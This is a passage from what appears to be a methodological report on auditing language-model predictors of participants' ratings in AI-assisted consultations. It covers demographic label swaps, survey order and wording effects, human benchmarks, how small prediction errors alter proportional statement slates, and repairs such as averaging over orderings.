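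Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this gets the category wrong. The expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what sex means as a social status, so removing that expectation would change the category. They call such features constitutive rather than causal. Their clearest example is religion. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Mass help make Catholicism what it is, and are not effects of a separate trait of being Catholic. In a modular model, however, an analyst could move every Catholic from Sunday Mass to Saturday services at a temple without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or its other effects.

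Suppose a participant labelled Catholic writes, "I follow the teaching of my faith on this." If the auditor changes the label to "Jewish" but not the sentence, "my faith" now refers to a different religion with different teachings on abortion, and the prediction should change. A search for words that reveal the label would not catch this problem, because the submission never names a religion.

This objection applies most directly to plain label swaps. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) distinguishes changing an attribute with all else equal from changing it along with the traits it influences, and treats counterfactual fairness as the second kind. Letting the submission change with the label avoids some incoherent combinations, but it does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because the analyst still has to separate the attribute from its supposed effects before recalculating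 them.

Defenders of causal tests reply in several ways. Kusner and colleagues regard a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes a related proposal by Sen and Wasow, who see race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which a researcher can manipulate separately. Silva argues that the complexity of race does not rule out a causal role for some meaningful aspect of it. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids the modularity assumption by using backtracking counterfactuals. With these, a researcher keeps the causal relationships intact and asks what earlier circumstances would have had to differ for the person to be in another group.

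*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) gives the reply most useful to an auditor. When researchers send employers identical applications under different names, they manipulate a signal of race, not race itself. This is compatible with the view that race is socially constructed. A label swap is an especially clean case because the label is a line of text in a prompt, which the auditor can replace exactly. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann grant that one could easily tell a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility and observe the decision, but they deny that this isolates the effect of being Catholic.

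Critics answer that perception does not avoid the problem. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that researchers must say what race is before they can specify what it is to perceive someone's race. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* argues that all tests of discrimination depend on a theory of what race is and a theory of what treatment would be fair, though it does not oppose such tests. *Fair Enough?* (2023) adds that changing the declared origin on a CV changes how readers see the applicant, but leaves out everything a different true origin would have changed in the applicant's life.

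For preference predictors, the critics are right about interpretation, but the measurement is still meaningful. A label swap shows how the model responds to a line of text, not what the participant would have thought as a member of another group. An auditor therefore can't justify an expected shift of zero by saying that this is "the same person with a different gender". The justification has to be either a rule that labels should not count or evidence that people who write the same thing approve of the same statements whatever their group. Kasirzadeh and Smart suggest questions to answer before using a counterfactual, and three of them suit a label swap well: what the auditor takes the category to be, why the rest of the person is kept fixed, and what is lost by reducing the category to a single field.

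### Should a predictor copy people's inconsistencies?

People's own survey answers shift with order and wording, so even a perfect forecast would sometimes change too. Survey researchers explain some of these shifts by satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. As Rupprecht and colleagues recount, people often choose a middle option if the scale has one. When a survey offers no "don't know", people who would have chosen it tend to choose answers near the centre of the scale.

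A simple model separates the person's considered view from the effect of the format. If $v_i$ is participant $i$'s considered approval of a statement and $h(c)$ is the average effect of asking in format $c$, the rating they give is

$$u_i(c) = v_i + h(c) + \text{noise}$$

A model meant to forecast survey answers should predict $v_i + h(c)$. If listing "exceptionally" first raises real ratings by 0.2 points, the forecast should rise by 0.2 when the organisers adopt that order. A model meant to represent considered approval should predict $v_i$ in either format, so the same shift would be an artifact. The organisers therefore have to choose the model's purpose before the auditor can set the expected result.

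A model that forecasts people's answers should change its prediction only when people would change their answers. Rupprecht and colleagues separate changes known to sway people, such as reversing the answer options, from typing errors and paraphrases, which normally don't affect people's answers. A forecast that changes after a typing error therefore doesn't reflect how people normally respond. The prediction should also shift in the same direction as people's answers. In an online consultation, for example, participants read the scale and tend to favour the first option, so a model that favours the last option would be biased in the wrong direction.

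A forecaster should also respond only to the format that participants would see. If the organisers reverse the scale in the prompt but would show participants the original, the participants' expected answers don't change, so the prediction should stay the same under both purposes.

The argument against copying these effects in a consultation is that organisers could not defend the result to the public. Nobody would accept that a statement represents the town because its supporters happened to see "exceptionally" at the top of the list. If the effect comes from answering with little effort, it also doesn't show what people would endorse after thinking it over. For example, a forecast of ratings doesn't distinguish people who choose the middle of the scale because they have no opinion from people who hold moderate views.

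But considered approval is hard to determine. Nobody can observe $v_i$ directly, and some people may have no settled view until they are asked, in which case the format helps create the opinion. Designers who try to predict what people would think on reflection may also end up predicting their own views instead. A modest compromise is to predict the average rating over several reasonable formats, such as both directions of the scale. This removes the effect of any single arbitrary choice without requiring designers to guess what participants would say on reflection.

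The choice of purpose also affects accuracy tests. If every real rating comes from a survey that lists "exceptionally" first, a model that copies the 0.2-point effect will look more accurate than one that correctly predicts $v_i$. Organisers who want considered approval should show the scale in one direction to a random half of the participants and reversed to the rest, then judge the predictor against both sets of ratings.

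## How can legitimate sensitivity be separated from artifact in the data?

To test whether a label shifts predictions by the right amount, an auditor has to compare the shift with real people's ratings. These ratings must come from participants who gave a submission, stated their group and then rated the new statement themselves. For groups $a$ and $b$, the auditor calculates three quantities. Ratings are rescaled from 0–6 to 0–1, so one step on the original scale is about 0.17.

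- **Raw group difference:** the average rating in group $a$ minus the average in group $b$, whatever people wrote.
- **Conditional group difference:** the difference that remains among people with similar submissions, averaged over submissions.
- **Model's shift:** the average change in predicted rating when the auditor changes the label from $b$ to $a$ and leaves the submission alone.

$$D_{\text{raw}} = \mathrm{E}[u \mid a] - \mathrm{E}[u \mid b], \qquad D_{\text{cond}} = \mathrm{E}_s\big[\Delta(s, \alpha)\big], \qquad D_{\text{model}} = \mathrm{E}_s\big[f(s_a, \alpha) - f(s_b, \alpha)\big]$$

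The excess is $D_{\text{model}} - D_{\text{cond}}$.

In an illustrative case, women rate a statement 0.10 higher than men do, but only 0.04 higher than men with similar submissions. Changing the label from "man" to "woman" raises the predicted rating by 0.15. That is 0.11 more than the difference between women and men with similar submissions, so nearly three quarters of the shift is an artifact.

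An auditor who used the raw difference as the benchmark would put the excess at 0.05, less than half the true figure. The other 0.06 of the raw difference comes from differences between women's and men's submissions. The predictor can already account for that part from the text, so the label should add only what the text leaves out. If this predictor uses the text correctly, its predicted gap between the real women and men will be 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.21, about twice the true gap. Comparing predicted and real gaps is a useful first check because it requires no matching, but it can miss a problem if the model underuses the text and overuses the label.

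The choice of benchmark can reverse the conclusion. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) repeated the workplace-survey swaps on 13 models that it classes as decision models. Changing the job role moved their answers by a median of 0.22 human standard deviations, which looks too small compared with the 0.46 difference between real managers and non-managers. But if the human difference is only 0.22 after conditioning on other attributes, that shift is the right size, and the generative models in the original audit, with a median shift of 0.47, show about double the real effect of role.

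This analysis assumes that organisers accept a demographic label as evidence. If they require strict invariance instead, no shift is permitted, so the entire 0.15 shift counts as excess.

### Finding people who wrote the same thing

Matching people on free text is difficult because no two participants write the same three sentences. A limited search found no published study that does this to benchmark a label swap. One approach is for reviewers who cannot see the labels to record each submission's stance, strength, exceptions and reasons, so that the auditor can compare people with the same record. Another is a regression:

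$$u_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_i + \beta_2 f(s_i) + \beta_3 x_i + \text{error}$$

Here $A_i$ is 1 for group $a$ and 0 for group $b$, $f(s_i)$ is the prediction without any label, and $x_i$ is the participant's rating of a similar example statement. The coefficient $\beta_1$ estimates the conditional difference.

Either approach will miss part of what people wrote, so the estimated conditional difference will include some of the difference that the text explains. If the matching captures only half of the 0.06 in the example, the auditor will estimate a conditional difference of 0.07 and an excess of 0.08. Crude matching makes the predictor look better than it is whenever both parts of the raw difference have the same sign, as they do here.

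The auditor can avoid matching by showing people from both groups the same short submission, keeping only those who say it expresses their view, and asking them to rate the new statement. However, people may endorse a text that they would not have written.

The number of participants is a more serious limit. GPT-4o's average error of 0.93 on the 0 to 6 scale corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale, if the errors are roughly normal. If ratings vary by that much among people with similar submissions, the conditional difference has a standard error of 0.04 when 50 women and 50 men rate one statement, which is as large as the difference. The excess in the example could then be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.19. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 800 people per group. More queries wouldn't reduce it, because they only make the estimate of the model's shift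 more precise.

Intersectional groups are smaller still. With eight Black women among 100 participants, the standard error for the difference between them and everyone else is about 0.07. Occhipinti and colleagues had many more raters but still limited profiles to two attributes, because narrower groups had too few people for a stable estimate. A statistical model can supplement the data from Black women with data from other women and other Black participants, but this can hide a difference specific to Black women.

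Groups may also differ in unmeasured ways. If the women in the sample are older than the men and the prompt does not mention age, part of the 0.04 may come from age. The label still predicts ratings in this sample, so a forecaster could use it. But the conditional difference would change if the organisers added age to the prompt or recruited younger women. A benchmark from one consultation may therefore not suit the next.

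When a swap contradicts the text, such as labeling the writer "man" when the text says "as a mother", there is no real group of people whose preferences show what the prediction should be. The auditor should leave such submissions out of both the model's shift and the conditional difference, so that the two figures describe the same people. The auditor can still use those submissions to test whether a redundant label changes the prediction. Adding the label "woman" to a text that says "as a mother" gives the model almost no new information, so the prediction should hardly move.

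### A correct average can be wrong for every individual

In the example, the conditional difference of 0.04 might be 0.20 for the 20 participants with the vaguest submissions and zero for the other 80. A model that shifts everyone by 0.04 would have no excess on average, but its shift would be 0.04 too large for the 80 people with clear submissions and 0.16 too small for the 20 with vague ones. The auditor should therefore calculate the excess separately for clear and vague submissions, and also test whether the predictions distinguish between individuals.

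Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, ran such a test on model predictions from four public datasets. They divided each person's answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it:

$$z_{pi} = \bar{z}_{\cdot i} + d_{pi}$$

where $p$ is the person and $i$ the question. The squared correlation between predicted and real deviations was between 1.8% and 10.8%. In all four datasets, giving everybody the average answer was more accurate than using the language model. On one of them, the model scored 75.8 out of 100 and the average answer 76.9.

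Some of a person's deviation is noise that no model could predict. In one dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variance in their deviations was stable. The model's squared correlation was 5.3%, about 9% of that stable share. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, and little came from a general habit of giving high or low answers. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

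In the largest set of persona comparisons, the highest squared correlation was 4.4%. That is a correlation of 0.21, which would put only about 57% of pairs in the right order if the data were roughly normal. A consultation should do better, because its participants write about the topic, while the personas in these datasets mostly consisted of general information such as demographics and personality measures. Even with these personas, the question-specific part of the model explained 13.4% of the variance in deviations on ten questions about support for policies, compared with 0.4% on 29 other questions. GPT-4o also scored 83.3% on within-statement comparisons in the abortion consultation, which suggests much better individual predictions.

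An auditor can copy two parts of this design. Asking some participants to rate the same statements again a few weeks later shows how much of their deviation is predictable. Reassigning the predictions for each statement to other participants shows whether the predictions contain any information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions, the squared correlation fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04%, so the original predictions did contain information about individuals, but only a little.

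Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, found a related problem in simulated populations. They measured how far each real respondent was from the most similar simulated one, taking all their answers together. A score of 1 means the simulation represents people as well as another human sample would, and higher scores are worse. Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on two US surveys. Drawing each answer independently from the real distribution scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other, better than every model. Correcting the models' answer distributions question by question improved their scores to between 1.13 and 1.23.

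This measures how well a simulation covers a population and does not test predictions for named people. But it shows who a simulation could leave out even when the responses to every statement have the right average and spread, such as participants who support legal abortion but oppose public funding for it.

### Placebo labels and richer submissions

An auditor can use harmless fields, such as the survey month or a favourite colour, as placebo labels after confirming that their conditional difference is close to zero among real participants. Models may still react to them. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which irrelevant details such as colour preferences reduced performance by up to 30 percentage points on tasks with right answers. If the average absolute change in predictions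 is 0.05 when the favourite colour is changed and 0.06 when the gender is changed, most of the gender effect could come from editing any field at all.

Shuffling labels among participants is another kind of placebo, but it also needs a condition without labels. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) found no evidence that people's demographic attributes improved predictions of where they would go next. Yet giving a language model other people's attributes reduced its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. An auditor who compared only correct and shuffled labels would conclude that the labels were useful, when the evidence shows only that wrong labels reduced accuracy.

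Statements on which groups agree can also serve as placebos. If the conditional difference for a statement is close to zero, any sizeable shift after a label swap is an artifact. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but Chen and colleagues found that these views explained up to about 67% of the variation in a model's answers. They also counted how often simulated groups differed by at least 25 percentage points when the real groups differed by at most 10. On the World Values Survey, this happened in up to 41% of cases.

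The auditor should also express the same attribute in several ways. If three equally informative wordings produce shifts of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, at most one can match the conditional difference, and the spread comes from the form of the label. No wording is a safe default, because the evidence is mixed. Lutz and colleagues found that using names brought the model's opinions closer to those of real groups, but Fröhling and colleagues cite a study in which stating the attributes outright worked better than implying them through names.

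When the auditor repeats the swap with more and more text, the label's effect should usually shrink, although a religious label becomes more informative once the text mentions "my faith". The human benchmark changes too, so the auditor has to recalculate it each time. These figures extend the illustrative case:

| Information besides the label | Human difference | Model's shift | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
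| None | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Three-sentence summary | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Full submission | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The model's shift falls at each step, as it should, but the human difference falls faster, so the excess grows. An auditor can detect this only by comparing the model's shift with the human difference.

Short submissions leave more for a model to guess. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a person and set them tasks such as describing the person's apartment. A separate model judged that 35% to 49% of claims, depending on the model, went beyond the evidence. On average, 10.5% of all claims were stereotypes and 31.1% were inventions. These tasks encourage invention, so the results are more relevant to generative queries than to predicted ratings.

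The study also gives a reason not to trust a predictor's own report of whether it relied on a label. The models that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most, although this pattern is uncertain with only 12 models.

### Does the label improve predictions of hidden ratings?

If a label carries useful information, adding it should make predictions of unseen ratings more accurate. The auditor hides some real ratings, predicts them with and without the label, and compares the errors separately for each group. The test should use different people from those whose ratings the organisers used to choose the prompt. Chen and colleagues held out whole respondents in this way when they fitted their demographic baselines.

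The measure of accuracy can change the result. Occhipinti and colleagues compare distributions with

$$s(p, q) = 1 - \frac{W(p, q)}{K - 1}$$

where $p$ is the predicted distribution, $q$ the real one, $W$ the Wasserstein distance and $K$ the number of rating levels. They then subtract the score without the label from the score with it. In their example about laws that tell women what to do with their bodies, the published probabilities imply that the label "woman" raised the score from 0.64 to 0.67. Yet the average prediction went from 1.0 too high to 1.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 4. If a consultation uses expected ratings, the auditor should judge the label by the error in the expected rating.

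A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the shift has the right size. Suppose two groups are equally large, the label-free prediction is halfway between them, and the label moves each group's prediction equally far in opposite directions. The label then reduces squared error whenever the shift is between zero and twice the conditional difference. If the conditional difference is 0.04, a shift of 0.07 improves accuracy even though it is almost twice as large as it should be.

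A shift of 0.15 would make the predictions only slightly worse. If ratings vary by 0.2 within each group, the typical error would rise from 0.201 to 0.207, which the auditor could easily miss in a test with 100 participants and one statement. The hidden-ratings test can show that a label makes predictions much worse, but comparing the shift with the conditional difference is a better way to tell whether the shift is too large.

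Labels are more likely to help on some statements than on others. Fröhling and colleagues gave six models personas, each described by five survey answers, and had the models predict responses to 20 questions in each of four surveys. The personas helped most on questions where people disagreed. Answers chosen for their correlation with the target question in real survey data worked better than answers a language model selected as important. Organisers who want to use labels should therefore look for past survey data on their topic before deciding which labels to collect. However, the study scored predictions only for whole populations, and many of the personas' attributes could be attitudes or behaviours, so it doesn't show that demographic labels improve predictions for individuals.

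The value of a demographic label for predicting an individual's views also depends on the topic. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) found that demographics added little on sports and entertainment, but people's earlier stances helped. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that even training models on demographics did not significantly improve predictions of how individuals rated texts, but training on their own ratings did. If organisers can ask each participant only one more question, asking for another rating on the topic will probably be more useful than asking for a demographic label.

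### Human references for order and wording

Once reviewers have set aside submissions that contain replies, revisions or phrases such as "as I said above", reordering the rest should not change the predicted preferences, so any shift beyond run-to-run variation is an artifact. For comparison, the auditor can also reorder the submissions that were set aside. If the predictions for these shift no more than the others do, the predictor may be ignoring the revisions.

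For changes in wording, the people who wrote the original text are the reference for whether a paraphrase keeps their meaning. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) used models to predict election results from short descriptions of voters. They wrote five paraphrases of the description by hand because language models' paraphrases were unsatisfactory, made a version of each with the sentences reordered, and had native speakers check the translations. But the description was a template, so it had no author whose opinion a paraphrase could distort. A limited search found no study in which people rated paraphrases of their own submissions.

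In a consultation, participants can do more than approve or reject a reworded answer. Each can rate whether it makes them sound less favourable to a policy than they are, equally favourable or more favourable, on a scale from −3 to 3. For a statement that supports the policy, the auditor then fits

$$d_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 r_i + \text{noise}$$

where $d_i$ is the shift in predicted approval and $r_i$ is the author's rating. A positive $\gamma_1$ means that predictions follow changes in meaning that the authors themselves recognise, which is legitimate sensitivity. If $\gamma_0$ is not zero, rewording moves predictions even when the authors notice no change. Individual shifts can still cancel in $\gamma_0$, so the auditor should also check how much predictions vary among paraphrases rated 0.

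Authors do not always rate their own words consistently. The auditor can measure this by including each author's unchanged answer among the paraphrases. If authors rate their own original at −1 or +1 a fifth of the time, a paraphrase with a rating of 1 may not have changed the meaning at all, and a small shift in its prediction could be either justified or an artifact.

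## Can small shifts in predictions change the collective outcome?

Unstable predictions can change which statements appear on the slate if the procedure has cut-offs, even when the shift is far too small to show up in an average. The public sees the slate and not the predicted ratings, so this is mainly what organisers need to know about.

Boehmer and colleagues limit the total length of the slate instead of the number of statements, and each participant controls an equal share of the words. With $n$ participants and a budget of $B$ words, a statement of $c$ words needs

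$$q(c) = \left\lceil \frac{c\,n}{B} \right\rceil$$

approvers, where the brackets mean rounding up. If 100 people share 100 words, a 20-word statement needs 20 approvers.

The procedure starts with a high approval level and repeats four steps until everyone is represented:

1. Generate candidate statements of a given length for the people who are not yet represented.
2. Count how many of those people have a predicted rating at or above the approval level for each candidate, and take the candidate with the most.
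3. Check whether it has the $q(c)$ approvers it needs. If not, try another length, and lower the approval level once every length has failed.
4. If it does, add it to the slate and remove the $q(c)$ people with the highest predicted ratings for it.

### Two people below the line

Suppose the approval level is 4.5 and 21 people have a predicted rating of at least 4.5 for a 20-word statement. The procedure adds the statement and removes 20 people. An auditor then reorders the submissions and runs the procedure again. Two of the 21 ratings fall from 4.6 to 4.4, and the statement fails because it has 19 approvers instead of the 20 it needs. The average predicted rating across all 100 participants has fallen by 0.004 points.

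The procedure now tries shorter statements. A 12-word version has 12 approvers, so the procedure adds it to the slate and removes those 12 people from the pool. When the approval level drops to 4, the 20-word statement would have had 26 approvers, but only 14 of them remain, so it can no longer be added at that level. The slate now gives this position 12 words instead of 20, and the other 14 people must be matched to other statements.

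Boehmer and colleagues describe the same pattern in their own slates, without any change to the input. A long statement narrowly fails, loses some of its supporters to shorter statements, and still falls short after the approval level drops. The resulting slates are fragmented. One slate for 80 reviews of a birth control pill has 14 statements, including "This pill works well after initial side effects settle down" and a near copy that ends in "subside". The last statement, "Disappointing", represents one reviewer.

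The earlier procedure by Fish and colleagues has no such test, because it always adds the best candidate it finds. But a small shift can change which candidate is best or which twenty people are removed.

### What happens if every prediction is nearly right?

Boehmer and colleagues call a predictor $\beta$-accurate if every prediction, for any participant and any statement, is within $\beta$ of the person's true rating. Their guarantee protects groups from being overlooked. It applies when a group is large enough to be entitled to a particular statement and every member would rate that statement $\theta$ or higher. With exact predictions and perfect generation, the procedure then matches at least one member to a statement they rate $\theta$ or higher. With $\beta$-accurate predictions, the guaranteed rating is only $\theta - 2\beta$.

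The two $\beta$s come from different errors. The predictor may underestimate each group member's rating of the statement by up to $\beta$, so each predicted rating is at least $\theta - \beta$. Once the approval level has fallen to $\theta - \beta$, the group's budget covers the statement if no member has been removed. So the procedure must remove at least one member at that level or a higher one. That person's predicted rating for their own statement is at least $\theta - \beta$, but this prediction may be too high by another $\beta$.

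Errors in generation weaken the guarantee further. If the generated statements fall short by $\delta$ rating points, the guaranteed rating is $\theta - 2\beta - \delta$, and Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure using such queries can guarantee a higher one. If the generator finds only 80% of the possible support, a group needs 25 members instead of 20 for the guarantee to cover it.

The guarantee applies only to the slowest version of the procedure, which tries every length up to the full budget and, at each approval level, also requests statements aimed at all higher levels. A faster version requests statements only for the current level. If the predictor slightly underestimates how people would rate those statements, nobody counts as an approver, so this version loses the guarantee for any $\beta$ above zero. The system that Boehmer and colleagues ran tries only selected lengths,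 so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it either.

A bigger problem is that $\beta$ is the largest error, not the average one. GPT-4o's average error in the abortion consultation was 0.93 points. If those errors were roughly normally distributed, the largest of the 500 would be well over 3 points, so $2\beta$ would exceed the full range of the 0-to-6 scale. At that accuracy the guarantee rules nothing out, although the slate may still be good.

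### A lower limit on the error

If the predictions for two equivalent inputs differ by $d$, at least one is wrong by $d/2$ or more. So $\beta$ is at least $d/2$, and the slack of $2\beta$ is at least the largest gap a stability test finds between predictions for equivalent inputs. In the earlier example, the prediction was 4.1 under one ordering and 2.6 under another, so the guaranteed level is at most $\theta - 1.5$.

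The guaranteed minimum error is smaller if the two inputs aren't fully equivalent. Suppose a paraphrase drops a hedge and the true rating for the new text differs by $e$. If the two predictions differ by $d$, the larger error is at least $(d - e)/2$. With $d = 1.5$ and $e = 0.5$, that minimum is 0.5 points instead of 0.75. If $e$ could be as large as $d$, the test can't show that either prediction is wrong.

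The limit can also be far below the real error, since a predictor can be wrong by the same amount under every ordering.

### Can one approval replace the whole slate?

In the worst case, small shifts in predictions can change the collective outcome. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek, 2026) examines how much one changed approval can alter the result when a rule selects several winners. A small version of its example has six candidates, A1 to A3 and B1 to B3. Nine voters each approve a different pair of one A and one B, so each candidate has three approvals. A tenth voter approves nobody.

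The rule picks the most approved candidate, removes that candidate's supporters and repeats. If it breaks ties in favor of the Bs, it picks B1, B2 and B3. If the tenth voter then approves A1, A1 wins the first round with four approvals. Removing A1's supporters takes one approval from each B but none from A2 or A3, so A2 and A3 win the next two rounds. This one approval changes all three winners. Under a rule that picks the three most approved candidates without removing any voters, it could change at most one.

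The example relies on exact ties. Both sets of winners represent all nine original voters, so a slate can change completely without leaving anyone worse represented.

Real votes are usually more robust. In *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) studied 460 votes in which residents chose projects for their city to fund. They randomly redrew some of the approvals and recalculated the result, 100 times at each noise level. Even when each approval had a 25% chance of being redrawn, more than 95% of the originally funded projects kept their funding on average.

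Proportional rules, which aim to give every group of voters its share of the budget, were less stable. Under one such rule, the Method of Equal Shares, noise of 25% or less changed the outcome in most reruns for 41% of the votes, compared with 17% under a rule that considers projects in order of approvals. Under the Method of Equal Shares, supporters pay for each project from their own share of the budget, much as participants use up their share of the words on a slate. One extra approval can change who pays for a project and therefore what those people can afford later. In one case, flipping about 55 approvals, or 0.026% of the total, reduced a funded project's chance of selection to 49%.

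These votes typically had at least hundreds of voters, so a consultation with 100 participants may well be less stable. The noise was also independent from voter to voter, whereas errors in predicted preferences are often correlated.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose 15 people clearly approve of the 20-word statement and another 12 are right at the approval level, where small independent errors give each a 50% chance of being counted as an approver. The average count is 21 approvers, but it falls below 20 in 19% of reruns.

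More participants would solve this. With 10,000 people in the same proportions, the statement would need 2,000 approvers and would get 2,100 on average. The errors would largely cancel in the total, so the statement would almost never fail.

Suppose the 12 borderline people share a writing style that lowers their predictions by 0.24 points. With the variance of 0.13 from the ordering example, each has about a 25% chance of counting as an approver. The average number of approvers drops to 18, and the statement passes in about 16% of reruns. With 10,000 participants, it would almost never pass. Adding participants averages out independent errors but makes the effect of a shared shift more certain. The same is true of a shift that favours one position or demographic group.

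A procedure that picks the candidate with the highest count tends to pick one whose errors happen to inflate its count, so independent errors don't cancel. Boehmer and colleagues use eight generation attempts for each length and approval level. If eight candidates each have 19 approvers on average, and the counts vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.7, the highest count will average between 21 and 22, and a statement that should narrowly fail will usually pass.

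Boehmer and colleagues also tested random errors in simulations with 60 artificial participants whose true preferences they knew. With exact queries, neither the slow nor the fast version overlooked a group. With $\beta = 1$ and moderate errors in generation, the slow version overlooked a group in 45% of simulated consultations and the fast version in 65%. The slow version's average score for how well people liked their matched statement fell by only 5%, but the tenth-percentile score fell by 35%, so an organiser who looked only at the average would miss most of the damage.

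In a harsher test, every prediction was off by the full $\beta$ and the generator returned the worst statement its error limits allowed. The slow version then overlooked a group in 68% of cases. Each prediction was still equally likely to be too high or too low. Neither test shifted a whole group's predictions in the same direction, an error that adding participants can't fix.

Systems that produce one joint statement avoid the later rounds, but small shifts in predictions can still change their outcome. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) choose the statement that is best for the least satisfied person, so a mistake about one person can decide the result, however many others take part. The Habermas Machine, which helps small groups agree on a statement, uses a simulated election to choose among candidate statements. Participants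 then rank statements themselves, so they can correct some of the prediction errors (*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, 2026).

### How often does each statement survive?

A brief search found no published experiment that reran a whole slate on reordered or reworded submissions, though one may exist. The nearest evidence comes from Boehmer and colleagues, who used a second predictor as a judge. For each of their four slates, they sampled 100 statements that the system had generated and checked whether a large enough group of people would have preferred each one to the statements they were matched to. By the judge's scores, this was true of 5% to 19% of the sampled statements, depending on the slate. Using those scores to rematch people to the same slate of statements would typically have raised average satisfaction by about 15%. Some of that gain comes from using the same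 scores to match people and to measure their satisfaction, but it suggests that which statement is taken to represent each person depends on the predictor.

An auditor can measure slate stability directly by adapting the method of Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, who report the share of reruns in which each project wins funding. The auditor fixes the pool of candidate statements, since newly generated ones would be worded differently each time. For each rerun, the auditor scores the pool on a changed version of the submissions and repeats the selection. Reruns on the unchanged submissions provide the baseline. The table shows invented results from 100 reruns of each kind.

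| Statement | On the published slate? | Identical input | Reordered | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| B | Yes | 94% | 52% | 49% |
| C | No | 6% | 47% | 50% |
| D | Yes | 61% | 58% | 60% |

Statement A is secure. B and C are effectively tied, and B is on the published slate only because of the order and wording the organisers happened to use. Repeating only the original input would not have revealed this. D is also unstable, but because its results vary from run to run. Reordering and paraphrasing make almost no difference to it. With 100 reruns, the standard error of each share is at most 5 percentage points, so the small differences for A and D mean little.

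The auditor can also change a quarter of the submissions, then half, then all of them. In the budgeting votes, some projects' chance of funding kept falling as the noise increased, which suggests that they had won by luck. For others, the chance fell to about 50% and stayed there, like a tie. For a third group, it fell and then recovered, and the auditor needs to examine these projects individually.

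A test with a fixed pool can't detect effects on generation, so the auditor should also run the complete procedure several times. This takes much more time and computation. Each run by Boehmer and colleagues took 31 to 65 minutes and used up to 25 million input tokens, so 100 runs in sequence would take two to four and a half days.

Across complete runs, the auditor needs to compare views instead of exact statements. Reviewers can group statements that express the same view, and the auditor can report how often each view appears and how many words it gets. Grouping also helps with near duplicates. If the two versions of "works well after initial side effects" each appear in half the runs, but every run includes at least one of them, the view is stable.

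Finally, the auditor should report survival for each participant, which is the share of reruns in which the slate matches them to a statement they would approve of. Approval can be judged by one fixed set of predictions from the original submissions, but participants' own ratings are better. This matters because a slate could keep four of its five statements in every rerun while the same 20 people lose the statement they approve of each time.

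## Can an unstable predictor be repaired?

Organisers can reduce most of the faults that a stability test finds, but making two predictions agree doesn't necessarily bring either one closer to the participant's real rating, so they should measure both stability and accuracy before and after a repair. A limited search found no experiment that did this for predictions of individuals' approval, so most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and document scoring.

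### Averaging over orderings

To reduce order effects, organisers can run the same query under several orderings and average the predicted ratings. Averaging over every possible ordering would remove the effect entirely, apart from run-to-run variation. For one participant's five rated examples, this takes 120 queries per prediction, which is expensive but possible. But ten submissions in one generative prompt have

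$$10! = 10 \times 9 \times \dots \times 1 = 3{,}628{,}800$$

orderings, which would take 42 days at one query per second. Twenty submissions have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$.

A random sample of orderings is usually good enough. If each of $m$ orderings runs once, their average differs from the average over all orderings by a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{order}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{m}}$$

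With the variances from the earlier ordering example (0.09 and 0.04), the standard error is 0.36 for one ordering, 0.18 for four and 0.09 for sixteen. Halving the standard error takes four times as many queries. Averaging four orderings cuts the share of comparisons that differ by more than 0.5 points from 33% to about 5%.

Organisers can also choose the orderings so that every item appears once in every position. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) describes doing this by rotating the answer options, which multiplies the computation by the number of options. With five rated examples, five rotations put each rating last once, so the effect of copying the last rating no longer depends on the original order.

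In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) averaged four rotations on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 54.8%, and the share of reorderings that changed the answer fell from 42% to 19%. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 71.2%, and the share fell from 28% to 15%. But when they degraded the smaller model until it scored no better than chance, averaging barely helped, because it can only bring out information that the model is already using.

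*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) compared several repairs on one small model that chooses among listed options, using seven datasets of exam questions, customer requests and web tasks. The gap in the table is the model's average accuracy minus the share of questions it answered correctly under every order tested.

| Repair | Gap (points) | Average accuracy (%) |
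|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 67.9 |
| Average of 2 random orders | 7.0 | 68.3 |
| Average of 4 random orders | 5.0 | 68.5 |
| Average of 8 random orders | 3.5 | 68.7 |
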